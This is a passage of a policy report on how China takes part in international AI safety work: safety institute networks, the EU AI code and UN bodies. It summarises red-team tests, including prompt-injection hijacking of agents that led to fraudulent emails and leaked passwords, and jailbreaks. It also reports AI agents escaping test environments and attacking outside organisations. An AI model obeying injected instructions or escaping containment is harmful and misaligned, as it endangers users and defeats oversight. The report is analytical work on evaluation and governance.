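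In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which is for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the document's advice. Evaluators should decide exactly what a test is for before choosing questions, keep settings and scoring rules constant so results are comparable, try repeatedly to draw out what a model can do, and keep good logs. The members' next subject is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

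### Who decides on membership

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues found that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making any other decision. It had no secretariat, and the British and American institutes did most of the organising. Kenya's late arrival suggests that the United States had the main say over the founding list. As coordinator, Britain now helps to shape the network's scientific work, but it did not mention any power to admit countries when it announced the role. In such an informal group, a large member that objected to China could presumably keep it out without a vote.

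Raimondo described cooperation without China as a starting point. In NPR's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act" on AI* (2024), an interviewer asked her in May how effective the new safeguards could be without China. She answered that the United States ultimately wanted as many countries as possible to participate but was "beginning with our like-minded countries". She said she could imagine a common standard with China on AI in nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. The US Department of Commerce (2024) also quoted her on coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners" in its notice of the first meeting.

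By September the organisers had announced the network's members, which did not include China. Raimondo said they were still working out which other scientists might attend, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. Some Chinese experts attended as individuals. They would have heard, or heard about, a recorded message in which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, stressed that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road".

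There is good evidence that Washington preferred to start the network without China, but none that it rejected a request from China to join. There is no public record of China being invited or applying. DigiChina thought that China had not formally joined at least partly because it had no safety institute.

China's lack of a safety institute was not a complete barrier to taking part. In its notice, the Commerce Department asked for experts from each member's safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", and China had several such offices. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for instance, is part of the industry ministry and tests AI models on its own platform. Kenya and Australia were also admitted even though their plans for an institute were uncertain. China could therefore have sent a representative to San Francisco if the organisers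 had wanted its government there.

In 2024, a foreign official who wanted to invite China's safety institute would have had trouble knowing which one to invite. Singer and colleagues write that groups in both Beijing and Shanghai founded institutes that year, that several seemed to be bidding for the national role, and that websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute.

The launch of CnAISDA in February 2025 removed most of this difficulty, but China still had not become a member by July 2026. Neither had any other country. The network had the same ten members as in November 2024, even though Raimondo had told its first meeting that more members were "underway" (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*) and India had announced an institute in January 2025. China's continued absence is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate exclusion than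 its absence at the founding, when American officials were choosing whom to include.

### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

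Singer and colleagues were surprised that CnAISDA included the China Center for Information Industry Development, because the center had played only a small part in international AI policy. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does some military-industrial work. Singer and colleagues suggest that it could provide administrative support to CnAISDA, or that it may represent economic development interests among members who care more about safety.

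CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, as are its best-known representatives. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who studies AI policy, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has done the most to introduce the association to foreigners, although its website does not mention her. When the association launched, the website listed ten experts but no director, and did not explain the experts' roles.

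CnAISDA's authority is just as hard to establish. Fu has said that the government supported its creation, but not which part. Singer and colleagues thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, which had recently taken a larger role in AI policy. If so, the association would have a powerful patron other than the internet regulator, the science ministry and the industry ministry, which had written most of China's AI rules.

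The British and American institutes began as new government organisations that tested models themselves. Britain's started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. CnAISDA has to rely on its members' engineers to work on a model, while the British and American institutes can use their own. This difference doesn't come from legal power, since Raimondo described the American institute as "not a regulator" either.

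Three of those members, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI, have done substantial testing. Between them, they and other Chinese testers check for answers that the government considers harmful to the country's image, and for dangers that Western institutes would recognise, such as a model helping a user make a toxic chemical. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. A foreign institute that wanted to compare results would therefore have competent people to talk to, but might first need to clarify what they had measured.

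CnAISDA's structure as a coalition of existing organisations is not in itself a reason for keeping China out, because Canada and France also assembled their institutes this way. CnAISDA is closer to the original British idea than some newer institutes are in its attention to extreme risks. Its launch document calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. When France and India announced their institutes, neither mentioned that people might lose control of advanced AI.

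That document is also the closest China has come to publishing a request for admission. It proposes that the UN be the main place for negotiations, while safety institutes around the world share good practice and exchange research and technical tools. CnAISDA says its purpose is to represent China in dialogue and collaboration with such institutes. By February 2025, people with official backing were asking for roughly the kind of cooperation the network carries out, even if China had kept its distance from Western-led safety work in 2024, as some Chinese scholars claimed.

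CnAISDA met foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, but its influence within China is less certain. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the obstacles it still faced in turning ambition into influence. A year later, the Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for large models, according to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The risks it covers include data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. The benchmark could give China a common method to bring to foreign testers, but data leaks and hallucinations have little to do with weapons or loss of control.

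### Inside a joint test

The network carried out its first joint test before it met in San Francisco. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a multilingual evaluation, meaning that testers questioned a model in several languages. A second exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025, went further.

The testers first chose five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. They then prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The exercise covered ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

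The teams then gave the prompts to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large from France and Gemma 2 from Google. Another AI model judged whether the answers were acceptable. Human reviewers who understood the language also judged answers, so that the teams could compare their judgments with the AI model's.

The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The automatic judge's reliability also varied. The testers concluded that translators should adapt prompts to local culture, teams should test the judge's instructions thoroughly before relying on them, and human reviewers need clearer guidelines.

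These lessons matter more than the models' scores. If a tester translates an English slang word for a drug literally into Telugu, the model may give a harmless answer only because the translation has lost the slang meaning, and the tester will record a working safeguard. Anyone who adds up such results across countries will overestimate the model's safety.

Two of the ten languages tested were Chinese, but no institution from mainland China took part. Chinese testers can read the published findings, but they had no chance to suggest other harms to test for, correct the Mandarin prompts or look at individual answers on which the reviewers and the automatic judge disagreed. Similarly, anyone can read the British institute's guidance summary, but only members of the network wrote it. The summary builds mainly on an American document from NIST, which gives some support to the Chinese complaint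 that Western methods are becoming universal.

The published list of participants in the second exercise includes nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, so China would not have met American testers there even if it had been a member. The same nine took part in a third exercise, on AI agents, later in 2025. Its main purpose was again to find out how to test AI systems. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

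The American and British institutes do the most sensitive work together. In November 2024 they published early findings from their test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had examined its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development before its release, and found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards, as TIME reported. OpenAI had also given both institutes early access to a new model that September.

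Adan and colleagues advised against extending early access to American models to the whole network. Companies share details of these models with the British and American governments because those governments have some power over them, and sharing the details more widely would increase the risk of theft. Membership would therefore have given China common methods and regular contact with other countries' testers, but not early access to the models, which Kenya and Japan do not get through the network either.

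### Testing Chinese models without Chinese testers

Western institutes can test many Chinese models without China's permission because developers such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with enough computing power can then run the models.

CAISI also had a political reason to do so. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute, it told CAISI to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries. In September 2025 CAISI published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks.

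In one group of tests, on hijacking, CAISI gave a model an ordinary task and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and gave away users' passwords.

In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than the American models did.

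DeepSeek's engineers could use the hijacking and jailbreaking results, which concern dangers that both governments recognise. But a Chinese partner would surely have objected to the test of political narratives, and the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the whole evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A Chinese reader could therefore easily dismiss the useful parts along with the political ones. Chinese testers could have repeated the experiments and either confirmed the figures or found a fault in them, which would have made the results harder to ignore in Beijing.

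Britain's institute has tested DeepSeek too. It found that users could get past the company's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again, according to a July 2026 summary in *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The newsletter also mentions estimates that a Chinese company could be as little as four months away from a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. If the developer published such a model's weights, nobody could recall them, and testing the model after release would be too late.

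### What rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall and colleagues, examines the risk of helping a rival through joint technical work. They accept that cooperation can advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, but argue that the risk depends on the kind of work. They include shared protocols (agreed procedures) and verification (ways to check whether somebody is keeping an agreement) among the more suitable subjects.

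A rule about repeated questions is a good example of a safe protocol. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request seven times out of ten. An American tester who asks once will get a harmful answer 30 per cent of the time. A Chinese tester may ask five times and count the model as unsafe if it answers even once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the Chinese tester will record a failure about 83 per cent of the time.

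The two testers examined the same model, yet one reports 30 per cent and the other 83. Each might suspect the other of dishonesty. If both agree to ask five times and publish both figures, the disagreement disappears. This rule does not make any model more capable, and the testers can adopt it without revealing which dangerous questions they asked. It would also help if one government ever had to warn the other about a model that had failed a test.

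Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities are much riskier to share. Suppose a team tests whether a model can break into computer systems, and the model at first succeeds in 20 per cent of the exercises. The team gives it better tools, rewrites its instructions and trains it on similar problems, and the success rate rises to 60 per cent. The higher figure is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, but a rival could use the same steps to make its own model better at hacking.

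The exercises can also be sensitive. They may reveal which weaknesses a government worries about, and if they end up in a model's training data, the model may pass later tests from memory. Canada's institute has proposed a compromise to other evaluators, which UK AISI summarises as "selective disclosure". Under this proposal, evaluators would explain what they tested and how, but withhold their question sets on weapons and cyberattacks and anything that would help people get around safeguards.

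These two kinds of work differ in how detailed they are as much as in their subject. The network's members published guidance that includes advice on drawing out capabilities, so they evidently regard general advice as harmless. Much of what the network has published, on translation, scoring and record-keeping, would be no more dangerous if shared with a Chinese member, because it is already public. The security argument is far stronger against including China in the British and American tests of unreleased models. It also has some force against including China in the private conversations around a joint exercise, where an expert may reveal more than any published guidance contains.

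Joint American and Chinese research on verification would be especially useful because it would address McGuire's objection that Washington cannot check whether Beijing keeps its promises. It would probably be harder to arrange than a common scoring rule, since reliable verification might require access to computers or records that both countries prefer to keep closed.

### Contact through other members

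Other members of the network have fewer reasons than the United States to avoid Chinese institutions. Singapore, which led the multilingual exercise, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. In 2025 it also hosted the American, Chinese and other scientists who drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. Britain's institute has also approached Chinese organisations.

BAAI belongs to CnAISDA, so knowledge about testing can pass between a CnAISDA member and the network through Singapore. But the knowledge most likely to be shared this way is published general methods, which are also the easiest for China to obtain without help. Testers usually need to talk to each other to learn the less obvious lessons, such as why two teams scored the same answer differently.

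American testers would find it especially difficult to work with BAAI because the US government has put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. Singer and colleagues thought that this listing and proposals in Congress to limit joint AI research with China could discourage contact with CnAISDA's members more generally. A 2026 plan for the US and China to exchange testing practices would let their specialists meet without China joining the network, but the restrictions on BAAI would still limit what they could do together.

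## The EU code: rules that reach Chinese developers without Chinese drafters

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could affect Chinese developers more directly than anything the network of safety institutes has published. The code is voluntary, but it sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, an EU law that applies to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer that ignores the code must still meet the Act's requirements.

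The law firm Paul Weiss describes the code as guidance on existing duties that creates no new ones. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, still considers it key to putting the Act into practice, because the Act itself gives only general instructions, such as to assess and reduce risks. The code's drafters decided what a careful company would actually do.

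### Who wrote it

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, asked for participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 joined the opening plenary on 30 September, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from the drafting period. They included model developers, companies that build on other firms' models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics.

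The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they drafted the code. They ran four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with identifying and assessing risks, technical safeguards, and how companies govern risk internally. Participants could comment on each draft at meetings or in writing. The process involved more than 1,400 stakeholders and over 1,600 written responses, according to figures that CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, passed on to its members.

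Model developers also had a separate channel in each drafting round, through which they could attend workshops and discuss the text directly with the chairs. The European Commission justified this by pointing out that the code was mainly addressed to developers.

American companies made good use of this. An AI Office official told Kroet (2025), a Euronews reporter, that their attitude to the code did not seem to have changed after Donald Trump returned to office, although the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the code. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). According to a critical article in Tech Policy Press that June, a few leading American firms had privileged access in the final stage.

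Whether anyone from China took part is uncertain. The code had no Chinese drafters in the strict sense that none of the thirteen experts worked at a Chinese institution, though one vice-chair, Rishi Bommasani, was at Stanford University in California. But the Commission's descriptions of the process name very few of the other participants, of any nationality. The Commission also invited public bodies "from all over the world" that work on assessing AI risks to observe the plenary, but did not list them. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's testing body, would have fitted that description.

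The European Commission published a participant list with the minutes of the first meetings on a later code, which covers labelling AI-generated content. For the general-purpose code, a researcher was still asking the Commission for such lists in 2026. Until those lists are easier to consult, one can responsibly say that no Chinese participant is publicly known, but not that China was absent from the meetings.

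Nothing in the Commission's description suggests that it barred Chinese developers, and they may not have applied. The plenary first met four months before DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention in Europe, and a Chinese company with few European customers had little reason to spend the winter commenting on EU drafts.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide are in this group.

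A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework describing how it will manage such risks. For each model, it then has to consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other dangers the model might pose.

Next the company tests the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. It has to define in advance which levels of risk it will accept. If a model exceeds them, the company must add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. It must also protect the model's weights from theft. Before release it sends the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning, and in most cases it has to involve outside evaluators.

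After release, the company must also monitor how people use the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A first report is due within two days if the model may have caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

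Much of this resembles the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, except that a regulator receives the reports. Companies still set their own limits on risk, which is a weakness because two signatories with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions and both claim to have followed the chapter.

### When a Chinese model falls under the Act

Suppose a company in Hangzhou with no office in Europe trains a language model and uploads its weights to a public website, where Europeans can download them for free. If the company did this as part of its business, it has placed a model on the EU market, because the Act covers models offered without charge.

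The deadline for compliance depends on a model's release date. Duties for providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains.

Most then depends on how much computation went into training. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters that the model uses for each piece of text, and then by the number of pieces, or tokens, in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

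6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold. DeepSeek would have had to train the same design on about 45 trillion tokens to reach it. One of the best-known Chinese models would therefore probably not have been subject to the safety duties, even if it had been released after the Act's rules began to apply.

Chinese companies might not learn this from the advice they get. Zhang Ying (2026), in a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, writes that leading Chinese models with 70 billion or more parameters have the full systemic-risk duties. The Act contains no such test. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them at once, which is why training it took comparatively little computing power.

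The threshold, which is based on training compute, creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. That power matters for Chinese developers, who have had to use chips sparingly, because an efficient company can build a capable and potentially dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

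The open-source exemption covers the Hangzhou company's model if the model stays below the threshold, its licence is genuinely open and the company makes no money from the model itself. The company then need not prepare technical documentation for the regulator or information for companies that build on the model, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Above the threshold, the exemption no longer applies, as the news site Arab48 (2026) notes. The company then has the same duties as OpenAI, including testing, security and incident reporting, and must appoint a representative in the EU.

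A company that has not signed the code can't point to it to show compliance, as signatories can. It has to show by other means that its measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code step by step, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. This applies to American firms too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in another way that it complies with the rest, and Meta declined to sign at all in 2025.

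Open weights also make the Act harder to enforce. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but collecting it from a firm with no European assets could be difficult. The Act therefore has most force over companies that want to do business in Europe.

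Some European companies already use Chinese models. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products from design to disposal, and Zhang mentions an Estonian firm, Floxy, that cut its costs by about 92 per cent by switching to DeepSeek. She attributes part of the demand to June 2026, when American export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline worldwide, reminding European customers that they could suddenly lose access to an American supplier.

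### Who has signed

The European Commission's regularly updated web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, xAI, in September 2026. The full signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, as well as smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. No major Chinese developer was listed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu.

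Zhang noticed the same pattern in the labelling code, which around 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. The only Chinese-funded signatory she could name was Lenovo, which mainly makes computers. She attributes this to conflicting pressures on Chinese developers. Those that sign in order to grow in Europe might run into Chinese restrictions on sending the weights of frontier models abroad, while those that stay out face higher compliance costs and have less say over the rules.

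Her second point applies even more to the general-purpose code. Drafting ended in 2025, but its signatories have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the code consistently. A developer can become a signatory by sending in a form. By signing, DeepSeek or Alibaba would gain a standing reason to discuss safety practice with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No other forum on frontier AI safety seems to be as easy for Chinese companies to join. None of the large ones has done so, which counts against the view that exclusion alone explains China's absence from technical work. They may fear their own government, see too little profit in Europe or hope that nobody will enforce the Act, but their failure to sign doesn't establish which.

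### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people at the time, about a third as many as Britain's institute.

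Its first step came at the end of the month. In an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers, whom she did not name. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. The requests are legally binding, and a company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine.

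In an October interview with several news agencies, including Germany's dpa, Virkkunen confirmed that some of the recipients were Chinese. The dpa report, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), mentions "several" Chinese firms but names none. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* adds her estimate that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright. Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than 30.

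She did not specify which questions the Chinese companies received, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. A developer that had not engaged with Brussels would fit the description of the group asked about copyright well. If all the Chinese recipients were in that group, the Commission has so far asked them about books and newspapers in their training data, and nobody has used the Act to ask how they would stop a model from helping to build a weapon.

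Later enforcement focused on two American companies. Over the summer, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to both firms about how many such incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what had changed since. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. The report mentions no Chinese company. This may only be because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, since the AI Office would not know to ask about an equally serious escape that a Chinese developer had kept quiet.

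In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups raise this problem in general terms. The most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, so the groups urge the EU to learn to verify claims about computing power and test results. Such claims would be hardest to verify when a developer's computers and engineers are all in China. If the developer releases the model's weights, however, the AI Office can at least test the finished model, as American and British testers have done.

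### Chinese rules on the same risks

Chinese organisations have written similar texts of their own. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers. It covers almost the same risks as the EU chapter: cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The procedure is similar too. A developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, tests the model against them, adds safeguards and keeps the process under review. The framework has two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and the developer should release a model that crosses it only with extra controls. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and a model that crosses it should go no further until the developer has reduced that risk. EU signatories also define levels of risk in advance,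 but the chapter leaves them more freedom in how to do so.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed domestic safety commitments that the Carnegie Endowment found very similar in wording to the Seoul commitments. Neither these commitments nor the Shanghai framework lets a regulator fine a developer that fails to test for weapons risks.

The Chinese government's guidance may be catching up. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the internet regulator published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026 and extended it to AI agents and open-source models. This account comes from a small trade site, so it needs some caution. Mills also describes penalties against apps such as Jianying, a video editor, for breaking labelling rules, which suggests that Chinese enforcement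 has focused more on labelling than on frontier safety.

Similar rules can evidently arise without joint drafting, but the European and Chinese drafters did not work in isolation. Both followed the usual order of risk management in other industries, and both could read American companies' safety frameworks and the international scientific reports on AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads those reports, also chaired the code's working group on technical safeguards. Ideas reached both sides through publications, without any need for shared meetings. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) expects the code itself to offer lessons to governments outside Europe in the same way.

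Publication works less well for numerical thresholds. A European company might decide not to release any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of completing a step in making a pathogen, while a Chinese laboratory might draw its red line at a 30 per cent chance of success. A model that raises the chance from 10 to 25 per cent would break the European company's rule but not the Chinese laboratory's. Because both developers have a threshold for biological risk, a reader comparing the headings of their documents would think they agreed. Their specialists would have to discuss actual tests to find the difference and decide which limit is more sensible.

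The EU code does not yet bring American and Chinese specialists together to exchange technical knowledge. American and Chinese companies send their answers separately to Brussels, which has good reasons to keep them confidential. If a Chinese model caused a serious cybersecurity breach, its developer might have to inform the AI Office within days, but the code would not require it to tell Washington or OpenAI. By the four tests of engagement, the code does well on its agenda and follow-up, but badly on meetings between specialists and technical exchange.

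Virkkunen has acknowledged that incidents of this kind cross borders. In November 2026 she said that Brussels was seeking global rules through the G7 and through two bodies that include China, the G20 and the UN.

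## China and the United States at the United Nations

China's place is more secure at the United Nations than in any other forum on frontier AI safety. It has one vote among 193 in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, and it usually negotiates alongside the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that includes most of the Assembly's members. The United States has the same rights in the Assembly, but since 2025 it has disputed that the UN should govern AI at all.

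### From two resolutions to two bodies

The American position was different in 2024. That March the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July China led a resolution on helping developing countries build their ability to use AI, with American support. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding.

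Neither resolution created a new body. Experts advising the UN Secretary-General recommended the UN Panel, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments accepted the idea in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, which also provided for the UN Dialogue. By then the two resolutions had involved the United States and China in the Assembly's work on AI, and they seem to have influenced the agenda.

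The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers both bodies, lists seven topics for the Dialogue. The first is the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in the same words as the American resolution. The second is the lack of AI capacity in developing countries, which was China's subject. The others are AI's effects on society, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, human oversight, and open-source AI. Catastrophic risk would fit under safety or oversight, but the list does not mention it.

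The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote on 26 August 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a summary of the meeting, includes statements on AI from the EU and the Group of 77 but none from the United States. At the same meeting, American diplomats demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it. They could have done the same with the AI text, but they let it pass without a vote.

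### What the Panel and the Dialogue can do

The UN Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects, and these reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The members' task is to bring together existing research, so the Panel has no mandate to test models itself.

The Secretary-General chooses 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

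China, the United States and Germany each have two members on the UN's scientific panel on AI, the maximum for any country. Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) identifies the Chinese members as Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Institute of AI, and Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The American members are Martha Palmer, a computational linguist, and Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota who works on AI for scientific discovery.

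The limit on nationality makes the American presence look smaller than it is. For example, the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Aleksandra Korolova under Latvia, but she teaches at Princeton.

Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for governments and cannot commit them to anything, but their independence can still be questioned. When the Assembly appointed them, Ukraine objected that the Russian expert had close links with state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Critics could raise similar questions about anyone who runs a publicly funded institute, in China or elsewhere.

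The Dialogue is open to every government, as well as companies, academics and civil society groups. It lasts at most two days a year, which leaves little time for detail. If each of the 193 member states spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take about 16 hours, or two working days.

Both bodies must also exclude military AI, a limit that diplomats tightened during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from June, mentioned only that the Global Digital Compact dealt with non-military matters. The next draft restricted the resolution itself to non-military AI. By 17 July the draft applied the restriction to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording.

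The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has interpreted the limit broadly. Its preliminary report (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Members can therefore study whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a state's weapons programme. The 2024 American and Chinese statement on human control over nuclear weapons is also outside the Panel's mandate. The UN bodies can discuss dangers the two governments might face together, such as terrorism or a model that nobody controls, but not what each fears from the other's armed forces.

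### Washington's vote against the Panel

When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States representative asked for a recorded vote. She called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

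The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. China and Russia voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, Newsday reported.

The vote was on the list as a whole, so by opposing it the United States also voted against two American scientists, who became members anyway. The United States objected to the UN's role, and nothing in its statement suggests that it thought these particular experts unsuitable.

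The vote also isolated the United States from governments that work with it on testing. Australia, Canada and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel, and all four belong to the network of safety institutes. Britain, which coordinates the network, also supported the Panel but asked Panel members to publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. American allies evidently think they can support a scientific body with Chinese members while belonging to a testing network without China.

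China used the occasion to influence the Panel's priorities. Its representative urged the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the experience of countries at different stages of development. China made this request as part of a large majority, while the United States had given up much of its influence over those priorities by rejecting the Panel altogether.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

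Five months later, the United States attended the first session of the Dialogue, which it had called an overreach. The US speaker, a White House adviser, spoke only about adoption and growth. Attendance did not by itself mean that the United States had accepted the authority of the Panel or the Dialogue.

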